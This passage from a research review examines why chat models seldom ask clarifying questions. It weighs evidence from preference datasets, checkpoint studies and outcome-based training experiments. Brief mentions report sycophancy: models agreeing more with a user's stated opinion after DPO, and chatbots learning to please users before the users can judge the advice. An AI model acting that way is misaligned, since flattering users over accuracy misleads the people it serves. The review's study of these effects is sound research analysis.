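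The effect looks tiny partly because only 20% of pairs differed in whether a reply ended with a follow-up question. Findeis and colleagues' figures imply that the reply with the question won about 43% of those pairs. Nearly every pair differed in verbosity, and the more verbose reply won about 58% of the time. So when only one reply ended with a question, the question reduced its chance of winning by almost as much as being more verbose increased it.

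Most closing questions offer more help rather than ask for clarification, and the user can ignore them. Raters can treat the two kinds of question differently. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" raised the win rate by 8 points, while raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions.

Closing questions did better in the other two datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined. The strength was 0.04 in PRISM and 0.02 in MultiPref, where both people and an AI model rated the same replies. In both datasets, when only one reply ended with a question, or one did so more clearly, that reply won nearly 60% of the time.

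The PRISM result seems to conflict with the 5-point penalty for follow-up questions found by Movva and colleagues. Length may be one reason. PRISM's raters strongly preferred longer replies, and a reply that ends with a question may be longer because the question follows a full answer. Movva and colleagues adjusted for length, but Findeis and colleagues did not. The traits they measured also differ, since a clarifying question need not come at the end of a reply.

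Deciding when the trait applies can also be hard. Two of the researchers labeled 101 Arena pairs by hand and agreed 90% of the time on whether closing questions distinguished the replies. Because the answer was usually no, Cohen's kappa was only 0.25.

Some newer models end their replies with questions more often than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, even though Arena voters mildly disliked the habit. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o on 500 Arena prompts. GPT-5-Chat had a strength of 0.46 for closing questions, meaning that it used them much more often than GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.10. Some developers must have used other feedback or decided that their models should end with questions. They could presumably make similar decisions about clarifying questions.

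### AI raters

In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, GPT-4 scored replies from several models on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Higher-scoring replies can then be paired with lower-scoring ones. Like the human raters, GPT-4 judged only the replies as written.

Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies in this dataset and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. These percentages don't directly show how often a reply with a question lost, because both replies in a pair may contain one. If questions appeared independently in the two replies, then when only one reply contained a question, that reply would have lost about 58% of the time. Since both replies respond to the same prompt, questions probably tend to appear in both or neither, which would raise that figure.

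This count includes questions of every kind, such as quiz questions the user requested, rhetorical questions that open an essay, closing offers of more help, and a weak model's repetition of the user's own question. It also doesn't separate ambiguous prompts from clear ones or adjust for length. So although the lean looks stronger than the one against clarifying questions in HH-RLHF, it shows only that questions were more common in the replies GPT-4 ranked lower, not that GPT-4 penalized clarifying questions.

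AI raters may undervalue clarifying questions. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely asked for clarification by default, so a rater that prefers replies like its own would also favor direct answers. This is an inference, because neither group tested whether the two tendencies are connected.

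AI raters may also prefer longer responses more strongly than human raters do. In MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues compared two sets of ratings by human experts, two by non-experts and one by GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A brief clarifying question would be at a disadvantage with all of them, but slightly less with the experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI raters, and to some extent non-experts, may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

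The comparison covers the five traits on which the raters differed most. Closing questions are not among them, so the differences on that trait were no larger than about 0.06. That could still be a substantial disagreement, because closing questions distinguished the responses in only 13% of the pairs in MultiPref.

Some evidence suggests that AI raters can reward good clarifying questions. In the Tulu 3 data, which AI models labeled, Movva and colleagues found that asking for clarification when information was missing or the input was unclear raised the win rate by 4 points, a small effect. Unlike the main HH-RLHF feature, this one specifies the circumstances in which the question was asked.

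A more direct test would give a rater or reward model an ambiguous prompt with three replies: a useful clarifying question, a pointless one and a direct answer. Repeating the test with a clear version of the prompt would show whether the scores depend on the need for clarification. The analyses of existing votes can't separate these cases because they rely on the replies the models happened to produce.

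### Whether the votes reflect real preferences

Even when raters consistently vote against clarifying questions, their votes may not show what they want from an assistant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often answer without having a settled opinion. Decades of survey research show that people asked about something unfamiliar tend to form a view on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question and whatever comes to mind. Some have no view but answer anyway.

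A rater who compares a clarifying question with an answer to a stranger's prompt doesn't need the information the stranger asked for and won't have to reply to the question. In HH-RLHF, the raters took part in the conversations themselves, but their needs may still have been less pressing than those of someone with a real problem.

Random votes would make a preference look weaker than it is. If half of the votes in HH-RLHF were coin flips, the other half would have to favor direct advice by 57 to 43 to produce the observed split of 53.5 to 46.5. A reward model trained on all the votes would still learn the weaker preference.

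Raters can also be consistent but interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who takes it to mean informative would reliably mark down a clarifying question, which gives the user almost no information. Having that person rate the same pair again wouldn't reveal the problem. Guidelines that explain how to judge a question, like those for HelpSteer3, might help.

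Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PRISM and a dataset of ratings of harmful content to see how much unreliable ratings matter. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm are more contested than many judgments of helpfulness, so the figure can't be applied to clarifying questions. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

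Raters' votes can shape a reward model whatever the raters meant by them. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters often preferred a harmful reply to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe reply in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, the figure rose to 46.2%, and performance in other areas did not measurably decline.

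This experiment changed the labels and kept the replies the same, so unlike the correlations, it shows cause and effect. But the preference against refusals was much stronger than the one against clarifying questions, and the researchers tested a reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. Reversing the votes against clarifying questions would be a poor remedy, because it would reward pointless questions along with useful ones.

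## Asking before and after preference training

Raters' votes lean only mildly against clarifying questions, and not in every dataset. Counting a model's questions at each stage of training is the direct way to test whether this preference affects the model. Shaikh and colleagues did this with two small open models in a paper at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. After preference training, the models agreed less with people about when to ask. But the rate of clarifying questions hardly changed, and in one model it was already close to zero before preference training.

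### The method

The paper is about grounding, the work people do in a conversation to make sure they understand each other. It covers three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments. An acknowledgment is a message that only signals understanding, such as "I see."

The conversations come from three public collections. In the first, crowdworkers give emotional support to someone with a problem; in the second, English teachers chat with their students; and in the third, one crowdworker tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The supporter, teacher or persuader is the expert in each conversation. Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each collection and cut them to that collection's median length, which was 22 messages for emotional support, 92 for teaching and 20 for persuasion.

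At each of the expert's turns, the model wrote its own message after a short instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist." It saw the real conversation so far but not its own earlier attempts, so the model and the expert always responded to the same conversation. GPT-4 labeled each message with at most one act. The base rate is the share of messages that contain an act, and kappa compares the timing of the model's acts with the human's.

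The first model they tested was GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. These were the base rates for clarifying questions:

| Conversations | Human experts | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% |
| Teaching | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% |

Even people rarely ask for clarification in these conversations. The persuasion row provides almost no evidence, since 0.28% of at most 1,000 messages is about three questions. The teaching conversations are the most informative because they are the longest. They contain up to 4,600 teacher messages, so the rates correspond to about 170 questions from the teachers and 26 from GPT-3.5. Those 26 matched the teachers' timing no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.004.

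Across all three acts, the paper reports a shortfall of 77.5% for GPT-3.5. This is an average of relative differences, and the rates in the paper's table give about 73%. The shortfall varies a great deal. GPT-3.5 asked the students nearly as many follow-up questions as the teachers did (11.6% of messages against 12.0%), so its shortfall there was in clarification and acknowledgment.

Many of the missing clarifying questions would have confirmed an understanding rather than resolved an ambiguity. Shaikh and colleagues read 160 cases in which a human had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 had not. Among those they could classify, 9% were clarifying questions that checked what the human already understood. For example, one supporter summed up a story about a cheating partner and a breakup and asked whether that was right. Another 8% resolved a real ambiguity, as when a teacher asked whether a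 student meant that the abbreviation "121" was not formal. A chatbot user with an underspecified request needs the second kind of question more, and nobody in these conversations had made a request like the football one and was waiting for an answer.

### Training Mistral step by step

Comparing OpenAI's models did not explain the gap. GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style model, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its emotional support messages, about as often as the human supporters. ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 asked them in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. All three models asked clarifying questions in fewer than 0.4% of messages. OpenAI had not published how it trained these models, so Shaikh and colleagues trained one of their own.

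They started from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. For SFT, they trained it for three passes over UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. For DPO, they trained it for three passes over UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 tended to give lower ratings to replies that contained questions. They saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each stage and used each one to rewrite the supporters' messages in the emotional support conversations.

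The model's agreement with the human supporters, measured by kappa, showed no trend during SFT but tended to fall during DPO. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and kappa was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline.

The rates are more complicated than the paper's summary that preference training "erodes" grounding suggests. The table below includes the Mistral models and a set of Llama models that another group had trained on human feedback.

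| Model | Clarifying questions | Kappa for clarifying | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | – | 27.87% | 12.89% |
| Mistral, SFT | 0.47% | 0.12 | 20.03% | 12.08% |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 | 15.99% | 19.11% |
| Llama, base | 3.01% | 0.14 | 15.59% | 15.28% |
| Llama, SFT | 2.24% | 0.14 | 15.21% | 16.73% |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 | 11.21% | 16.11% |
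| Llama, SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 | 12.12% | 14.05% |

Mistral asked clarifying questions slightly more often after DPO, though the confidence intervals overlap. Acknowledgments also became more common, and only follow-up questions declined. The share of messages with at least one grounding act rose from about 33% to 36%. The experiment is therefore evidence about where Mistral asks clarifying questions rather than how often it asks them.

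Even that evidence rests on very few questions. The 100 emotional support conversations contain at most 1,100 supporter messages, so the SFT model asked about five clarifying questions and the DPO model about ten. The kappas of 0.12 and 0.10 imply that only two or three of each model's questions came at a point where the supporter had also asked one. The DPO model matched the supporters about as often as the SFT model did and added a few questions elsewhere. With so few questions, labeling mistakes could easily matter. GPT-4's labels for clarification had an F1 score of 0.75 on a test set of emotional support messages that contained only five clarifying questions.

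The correlation over ten checkpoints is stronger evidence than the final pair of models, but all ten come from a single training run, so they are not independent tests. Shaikh and colleagues also began DPO from the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with the human supporters. If that checkpoint scored well partly by luck, we would expect later ones to score lower whatever the training did. But such luck would cause one early drop instead of a continuing decline, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The declines for follow-up questions and acknowledgments are more trustworthy because those acts are many times more common.

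### The low rate before preference training

After SFT, Mistral already asked clarifying questions at less than a sixth of the human rate, so DPO could not lower the rate much further. If single-turn ratings were the main reason models don't ask, the SFT model should ask fairly often, and the rate should drop after preference training.

A likely reason is that UltraChat gives models few clarifying questions to imitate. Only 11.83% of its samples contain a question of any kind from the assistant. This fits the rival explanation that the example replies contain too few questions.

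SFT may have an effect despite the flat line, because the first of the ten checkpoints came after about a third of a pass through the data. If the model picked up the style of its examples before then, all ten checkpoints would look alike. A comparison with Mistral before SFT would show whether this happened, but the published table doesn't include one.

The Llama models do have a base version, which asked clarifying questions in 3.01% of messages, almost exactly the human rate, but mostly at different moments than people did. The rate fell to 2.24% after SFT. That was the largest drop at any stage, though it amounts to only about eight questions and could be chance. Kappa did not change.

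After SFT, the Llama model still asked nearly five times as often as the Mistral model. The difference may be due to their training data, since Llama's came from human feedback collections and Mistral's from UltraChat, but the two also started from different base models.

### What preference training did to Llama

The Llama models, from the Archangel suite, were trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant's rated conversations, votes on Reddit comments, and HH-RLHF. One version used DPO and the other PPO. Shaikh and colleagues report that base rates fell by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after PPO, compared with the SFT model.

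These percentages are relative changes averaged over the three acts. Most of the decline comes from follow-up questions, which fell by 26% after DPO and 20% after PPO. Clarifying questions fell by only 6% after DPO and rose by 15% after PPO. Neither change means much, since they amount to one or two fewer questions after DPO and about four more after PPO.

The formula for ideal training predicted a much larger drop than the one observed, from 2.24% to about 0.6%, given the slight lean toward direct advice in HH-RLHF and a β of 0.1. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of the prediction in models trained on human votes. Possible reasons for the gap are that real training stops short of the optimum, that HH-RLHF was only part of the training mixture, and that raters may not object to questions in emotional support conversations.

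Agreement fell more clearly, with kappa for clarifying questions going from 0.14 after SFT to 0.05 after DPO and 0.07 after PPO. The model and the supporter both asked one in about five places before preference training and in two or three afterwards. The table gives no confidence intervals for the Llama models, but with so few matches they would be wide. Agreement on follow-up questions and acknowledgments also fell, by about a third after either method, and those figures are based on many more messages.

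The single-turn explanation may not predict this pattern. If raters undervalue questions, the model should ask less often, rather than at different moments. A more general change may be responsible. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The difference was small on average but grew over successive generations of the Qwen models. If post-training makes a model less human-like in general, its agreement with human supporters would fall even if raters had no view on questions.

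Later papers tend to cite the result in a simpler form. *STaR-GATE* (2024), which presents a method for teaching models to ask questions, states that preference training can reduce a model's "ability to ask follow-up questions." The table supports this if "ability" means how often the model asks follow-up questions, but it doesn't support the same claim about clarifying questions.

### Why a prompt raised the rate but not the agreement

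Shaikh and colleagues also instructed GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts: clarifying questions to check understanding or resolve an ambiguity, follow-up questions to continue the conversation, and acknowledgments to show empathy. They told the model not to overuse them.

The model still overused follow-up questions, which rose from 11% to 42% of its emotional support messages, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16%, or about a dozen. Their kappa was −0.017, which the paper describes as significantly worse than chance.

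That description makes the result sound worse than it was. A kappa of −0.017 at these rates means that none of the dozen questions came where the supporter had asked for clarification. But the supporters asked in only about 3% of turns, so a dozen questions placed at random would miss all of those turns about two times in three. The confidence interval excludes zero only because Shaikh and colleagues calculated it by resampling the same messages, which contained no matches, so none of the resamples could contain any either. The test gives no sign that the prompt improved the timing of clarifying questions, but it can't show that the prompt made the timing worse.

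The prompt did help with follow-up questions. Kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues had therapists and counselors write the next message for a sample of the conversations, and pairs of them agreed on follow-up questions with a kappa of 0.36. So the prompt closed more than half of the gap to human agreement, but it also led to many extra questions.

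The difference probably arises because the instruction specifies what the model should do more of, but not when. In emotional support, follow-up questions suit a large share of turns, so a model that asks more of them will often be right. Clarifying questions suit few turns, and the model has to recognize those turns without help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found a similar problem with questions meant to recover missing information. With prompts alone, models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to bring out what was missing.

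### Later checkpoint comparisons

No later study appears to have counted clarifying questions at the base, SFT and preference-trained stages of a chat model. Most newer work examines finished models. For example, Su and Cardie (2026) suggest in *Knowing but Not Showing* that rewards teach models to hide their awareness of ambiguity, but they tested ten finished models and no earlier checkpoints.

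*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the experiment, but it tests more broadly whether models hold back from a definite answer when a question doesn't allow one. In one example, a dog owner gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without stating the dog's weight. The paper applies this test to the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open series built on Llama 3.1. The models were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

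The table shows recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model held back, averaged over all the datasets in the benchmark:

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Preference training raised recall by ten points in both model sizes. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that it teaches models to answer regardless, because the benchmark's automatic judge accepted many kinds of reply as holding back, including "I don't know," a caveat, a clarifying question and a hedged answer. A model could therefore improve its score by hedging more, without asking more questions. DPO could plausibly increase hedging, since raters often prefer long and thorough replies, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not separate hedges from questions.

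Questions whose context lacks a key detail are an exception to the average. Recall on them got worse over the course of training, with a sharp drop at SFT. Some of these questions are math problems cut down to their final sentence. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that SFT data contain few prompts of this kind. As in the Llama models from Archangel, the most noticeable loss came before preference training.

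They separate questions with missing context from questions where the user's intention is unclear. The football example is closer to the second kind. They report that recall tended to improve through SFT and DPO in most categories, and name only missing context as a notable exception. Tülu 3 may also be a favorable case, because its AI raters slightly favored asking when information was missing.

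Training without preference ratings can also make a model guess confidently instead of holding back. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in one pair and from 0.71 to 0.43 in the other. Both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions. They often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought, and sometimes invented the missing detail, before giving a definite answer. The models in the comparison are from early 2025 and are no longer current.

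Researchers could now repeat the count of clarifying questions on better models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how models react to leading questions, used published checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The largest model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion roughly doubled at the DPO stage. Preference training can therefore sharply change how these models treat a user, so they are a reasonable place to look for an effect on clarifying questions. The results might not carry over to the leading commercial models, however. Recent ones resisted leading questions in a way that the open models did not at any stage of training, which suggests that their developers use some further step.

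### The examples and the labels

Other experiments changed the training data, and their results suggest that the behavior rewarded or demonstrated in that data matters more than the training method.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) started from finished Llama and Qwen chat models, which answered almost every ambiguous question directly. After further SFT on conversations that included clarifying questions, Llama asked on 68% of ambiguous turns and Qwen on 71%, up from near zero. The share of clear questions handled correctly fell by only one or two percentage points. So example replies alone can bring clarifying questions back after preference training, without any change to the ratings. But even when the Llama model had correctly asked for clarification, its final answer was right only 28% of the time.

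SFT can also teach a model when to ask, if the examples show it. The model in *When to Ask, When to Answer* at first asked in the wrong cases, then learned from the decisions of an oracle that knew how many questions each case required. After this SFT, it asked the right number in 89% of cases that needed two questions and 67% of those that needed three. People who write example replies for chatbots usually lack the oracle's information, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for chatbots.

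DPO can push in the same direction. *It Depends* (2025) studies sentences where a word such as "it" could refer to more than one thing. Its DPO training used pairs drawn from 1,338 responses in five languages, and the preferred reply was often a clarifying question or a hedge. After training, the model asked and hedged much more in all five languages. DPO also lowered agreement in Mistral, but the labels in that case favored different replies.

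However, the shift toward asking also appeared on test items where the reference was clear and a direct answer would have been better. The proposed remedy was to add more clear items to the training pairs. Labels that favor questions raise the rate of asking, but the model learns when a question is unnecessary only if the data also include cases where the direct answer is preferred.

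## An experiment that labelled replies by how the conversation ended

Labels that favor questions can make a model ask more, but that alone doesn't show that ordinary labels make models ask less because raters see only one reply. Testing this would require keeping the replies the same and changing only how much of the conversation the labels take into account. Zhang and colleagues came closest in 2024. They only "speculate" that single-turn ratings cause models to guess instead of asking, and most of their paper tests a remedy they call double-turn preferences. Models trained on labels based on how the conversation ended asked better questions than models trained on labels from a reward model that had learned from single replies. The experiment didn't test whether single-turn labels make models stop asking.

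### How double-turn labels work

The experiment used short factual queries that people had typed into Google. For each query, several annotators had looked up an answer, and they sometimes found different ones. Zhang and colleagues treated each distinct answer as a separate user who had typed the same words and expected that answer. They then labeled the replies as follows:

1. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions writes six of them, and a model fine-tuned to answer writes one direct answer.
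2. For each question, a user simulator that knows the expected answer replies on behalf of each user.
3. Another model reads the query, the question and the user's reply, and gives a final answer.
4. The final answer scores 1 if it exactly matches what that user expected and 0 if it doesn't. The direct answer gets a score for each user in the same way.
5. Each candidate's score is its average over all the users.
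6. The candidates form pairs for DPO, and the one with the higher score wins. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

One query in the paper asks where the Olympic Games were held in Greece. One user expects Olympia, the site of the ancient Games, and another expects Athens, which hosted the modern ones. The table shows how the scoring could work with three candidate replies. The results and the second question are invented.

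| Candidate reply | User expecting Olympia gets | User expecting Athens gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ancient or the modern Games?" | Olympia | Athens | 1 |
| "The Summer or the Winter Games?" | Athens | Athens | 0.5 |
| "Athens." | Athens | Athens | 0.5 |

The question about ancient or modern Games beats both other replies. The question about summer or winter loses to the direct answer on the tie-break, because it adds a turn without helping anyone. The labels therefore rank a useful question above the direct answer and a useless one below it. A rater who saw only the three replies might find it hard to make that distinction.

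Averaging over users shows the gain from asking, which a majority vote can hide, but the scoring favours questions. Each listed answer counts equally, however few people have it in mind. If 95% of the people who typed the query meant the modern Games, "Athens" would still score only 0.5. The scoring also penalises a question only when there is a tie, so a question ranks higher if it helps even one more user.

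### Better questions from models that always ask

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small base models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then trained each model further with DPO on pairs of its own questions, ranked either by outcome or by Starling, a publicly available reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons.

The test used 1,960 queries from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators had looked for additional interpretations of the same kind of Google query. The scores below are F1 for the final answers, from 0 to 100. An answer counted only if the user who received it expected that answer.

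| Model | How the questions were ranked | All queries | Ambiguous | One expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No ranking (SFT only) | 25.9 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 | Starling | 28.3 | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 | Outcome | 32.8 | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 | No ranking (SFT only) | 31.5 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 | Starling | 30.9 | 26.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 | Outcome | 36.5 | 31.7 | 42.9 |
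| Gemma | No ranking (SFT only) | 28.8 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| Gemma | Starling | 29.5 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Gemma | Outcome | 33.9 | 28.6 | 40.7 |

Ranking by outcome scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking by Starling. Every model in the table asks a question about every query, so the comparison shows which labels lead to better questions but doesn't test whether a model should ask or answer. Starling's rankings improved the overall score for Llama 2 and Gemma and slightly lowered it for Llama 3.

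Ranking by outcome also beat Starling by more on queries with one expected answer (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous queries (2.5 to 5.0 points). This is unexpected, because ranking by outcome should help most with ambiguous queries, and there was supposedly nothing to clarify in queries with one expected answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is clear. Their examples suggest that hints from the simulated user explain some of this. In one example, the query was how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia has. The direct answer was 600. When a model asked which islands the user meant, the simulated user replied that it meant all the "islands and islets." The model then answered "607 islands and islet," which matched the expected answer, including its odd wording. The simulator had access to the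 expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained all of it, but replies that contained part of it could remain. A real user asking how many islands there are couldn't have given this hint.

Simulated users could give hints in every version of the test, but only the outcome labels rewarded questions that drew out those hints. It isn't clear how much of the advantage over Starling comes from this.

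The two rankings also differ in ways other than how much of the conversation they take into account. The outcome labels used the answer each user expected, while Starling's ranking used only the query and the question. Starling is also a general-purpose model, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train it on this kind of query. A fairer comparison would use a single-turn rater that is given what the user meant but not the rest of the conversation.

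Looking ahead to the user's reply didn't always help, either. In another version, Zhang and colleagues ranked questions by how probable the expected answers became after that reply. For Llama 2, this version scored 27.2, slightly below Starling's 28.3, but for Llama 3 and Gemma it did better than Starling.

The example questions used for SFT also mattered. GPT-4 wrote half of them about ambiguities that human annotators had found and half about queries to which Llama 2 had given several answers. After DPO on outcome labels, Llama 2 scored 32.8 when SFT used both halves and 25.9 when it used only the first. That difference is larger than the one between outcome labels and Starling, but using both halves made much less difference for the other two models.

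### Models that could choose whether to ask

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer. For SFT, they combined the example questions with direct answers to the same queries. By the paper's counts, about 31% of these examples were questions. Because each query appeared with both kinds of reply, the examples gave the model little guidance on when to ask. For DPO, they drew pairs from the direct answer and the six questions, and used the outcome of the conversation to choose the preferred reply in each pair.

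| Model | Queries asked about after SFT | After DPO on outcomes | F1 after SFT | F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

In the paper, the average number of turns rose from 1.12 to 1.56 for Llama 2, from 1.40 to 1.57 for Llama 3 and from 1.43 to 1.61 for Gemma. These models asked at most one question per query, so Llama 2, for example, went from asking a question on 12% of queries to asking one on 56%.

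The experiment is good evidence that preference training can make a model ask more when the labels reward the result of asking. It doesn't show what effect single-turn labels would have had, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching model on them.

The models also learned little about which queries were ambiguous. Llama 2's choice to ask or answer agreed with the human labels for 53.7% of queries. Asking about the same share of queries at random gave 52.1%, and asking about every query would have given about 60%, because most test queries were ambiguous. The published figures imply that Llama 2 asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous queries and 53% of the clear ones. Llama 3 and Gemma did about as badly, agreeing with the labels for 54.0% and 54.3% of queries.

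The training data may explain this. Only about 10% of the queries in the collection used for training had more than one distinct answer. Each of the others had a single simulated user, so a clarifying question could beat the direct answer only by helping the model get that user's answer right. The labels therefore mostly trained the model to ask when it was likely to be wrong. Llama 2 did learn some of this. It scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices, on a measure of whether it answered directly when the query was clear and its answer would have been right.

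Another reason may be that the human labels are unreliable. One query marked as ambiguous asks when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, with 29 August 1949 and 7:00 a.m. as its two answers. A model that sensibly ignored the 7:00 a.m. reading would lose accuracy on these labels. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found implausible readings in AmbigQA and kept only the queries on which a Gemini model agreed with the human annotators about whether the query was ambiguous.

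Berant and colleagues deal with two other gaps in the double-turn labels, which put almost no price on a question and don't allow a hedged answer. In their training, an assistant can ask, answer, or give several answers at once, and its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. In the Olympics example, "Athens" earns 50 on average before the charge for its length, and a good question followed by the right answer earns 100 − α. Asking is therefore better than guessing if α is below 50. But naming both cities also gives each user the right answer, and it is better than asking if the extra words cost less than α. Models trained only to choose between a question and one answer can't learn to hedge in this way.

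### The missing control

An experiment that could settle the matter would start from one SFT model that sometimes asks a clarifying question and sometimes answers directly. People who knew what the user meant would compare candidate questions and direct answers twice, once without seeing what came next and once after reading the whole conversation. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each set of labels, using the same queries, candidate replies and DPO settings for both. They would then compare how often the two models asked questions about ambiguous and clear queries.

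If models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters see only one turn, the model trained on single-turn labels should ask about ambiguous queries less often than the SFT model, and the model trained on whole-conversation labels should ask more often. If both asked less, raters would seem to dislike the questions even when they knew how the conversation ended. If both asked more, the single-turn explanation would be wrong, at least for these queries. Additional single-turn labels from people who had to guess what the user meant would show how much that guessing adds to the problem.

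Zhang and colleagues had most of what they needed for a rough version of this experiment. They could have used Starling to compare their questions with the direct answers, rather than only comparing the questions with one another.

No later study appears to have run this experiment. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to help a simulated user write documents, rewarding some versions for the immediate reply alone and others for the next one to three turns as well. The versions rewarded for later turns produced better documents in fewer words, and an AI judge rated them more interactive. But the comparison didn't report how often each version asked clarifying questions, and a model can also be interactive by making suggestions or asking for feedback on a draft.

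Wu and colleagues give one example of the suspected mechanism. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately wrote the code and made several unrequested choices, such as removing common words. Another asked about the user's requirements first. An AI judge that rated helpfulness from the replies alone scored the code higher, while the reward that accounted for later turns scored the question much higher. This result matches the prediction of the single-turn explanation, but it comes from only one pair of replies.

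They also counted clarifying questions in a separate test that used questions about short passages. A model trained on coding conversations with the reward that looks ahead asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also did so on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The test didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it lacks the control that the document experiment had.

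*RLHS* (2025) has a design closer to the missing experiment but applies it to behavior other than asking clarifying questions. It compares feedback that evaluators give immediately with feedback they give after seeing a simulated outcome. It addresses the risk that chatbots advising people on decisions learn to make users feel satisfied before the users find out whether the advice was good.

Other results suggest that single-turn labels can teach a model when to ask if they reward the right choice. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model on conversations about financial tables, in which annotators had marked whether each turn called for a question or an answer. In the full method, the model also continued the conversation with a simulated user, and a reply counted as the worse of its pair if the final answer was wrong. Without this simulation, the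 model chose between asking and answering almost as well, with an F1 of 81.4 instead of 82.2, but it made worse use of the user's replies, and its score for answers that followed a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more ordinary kind of preference data, in which the preferred reply always came from a larger Gemini model and the rejected reply from a smaller one. With data from 100 conversations, training on these preferences gave an F1 of 61.3 for choosing when to ask, compared with 82.3 for SFT on the annotated replies. With 250 conversations, the difference disappeared. A small number of labels that ignore whether a reply asks or answers may therefore be a poor way to teach a model when to ask. But the two methods also used different replies, so the labels may not be the only reason for the gap.

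Rewarding the outcome may not be enough if the model never tries asking. Li and colleagues trained a model that asked no questions about financial tables after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning with a simulated user, it asked questions on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. The reward depended on the final answer and how informative the user's reply was, with a bonus for asking about queries labeled as ambiguous. Without the bonus, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries, even though it still earned more for a right answer. Li and colleagues point out that a model can't learn from a reward for good questions in conversations where it doesn't ask one.

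In November 2026, a separate team's paper, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), repeated the single-turn explanation without testing it. The team found that GPT-5.4 asked about only 5.1% of the ambiguous queries in AmbigQA, and Qwen3.5-27B about 1.1%. Training on other conversations, with rewards for what each question revealed and how it helped later, raised Qwen's rate to 16.3%. When the team removed the reward for later turns, the final answers covered less of what the user wanted, but the paper doesn't report how often this version asked. That version still rewarded questions for what the user said in reply, so it doesn't show the effect of single-turn labels.

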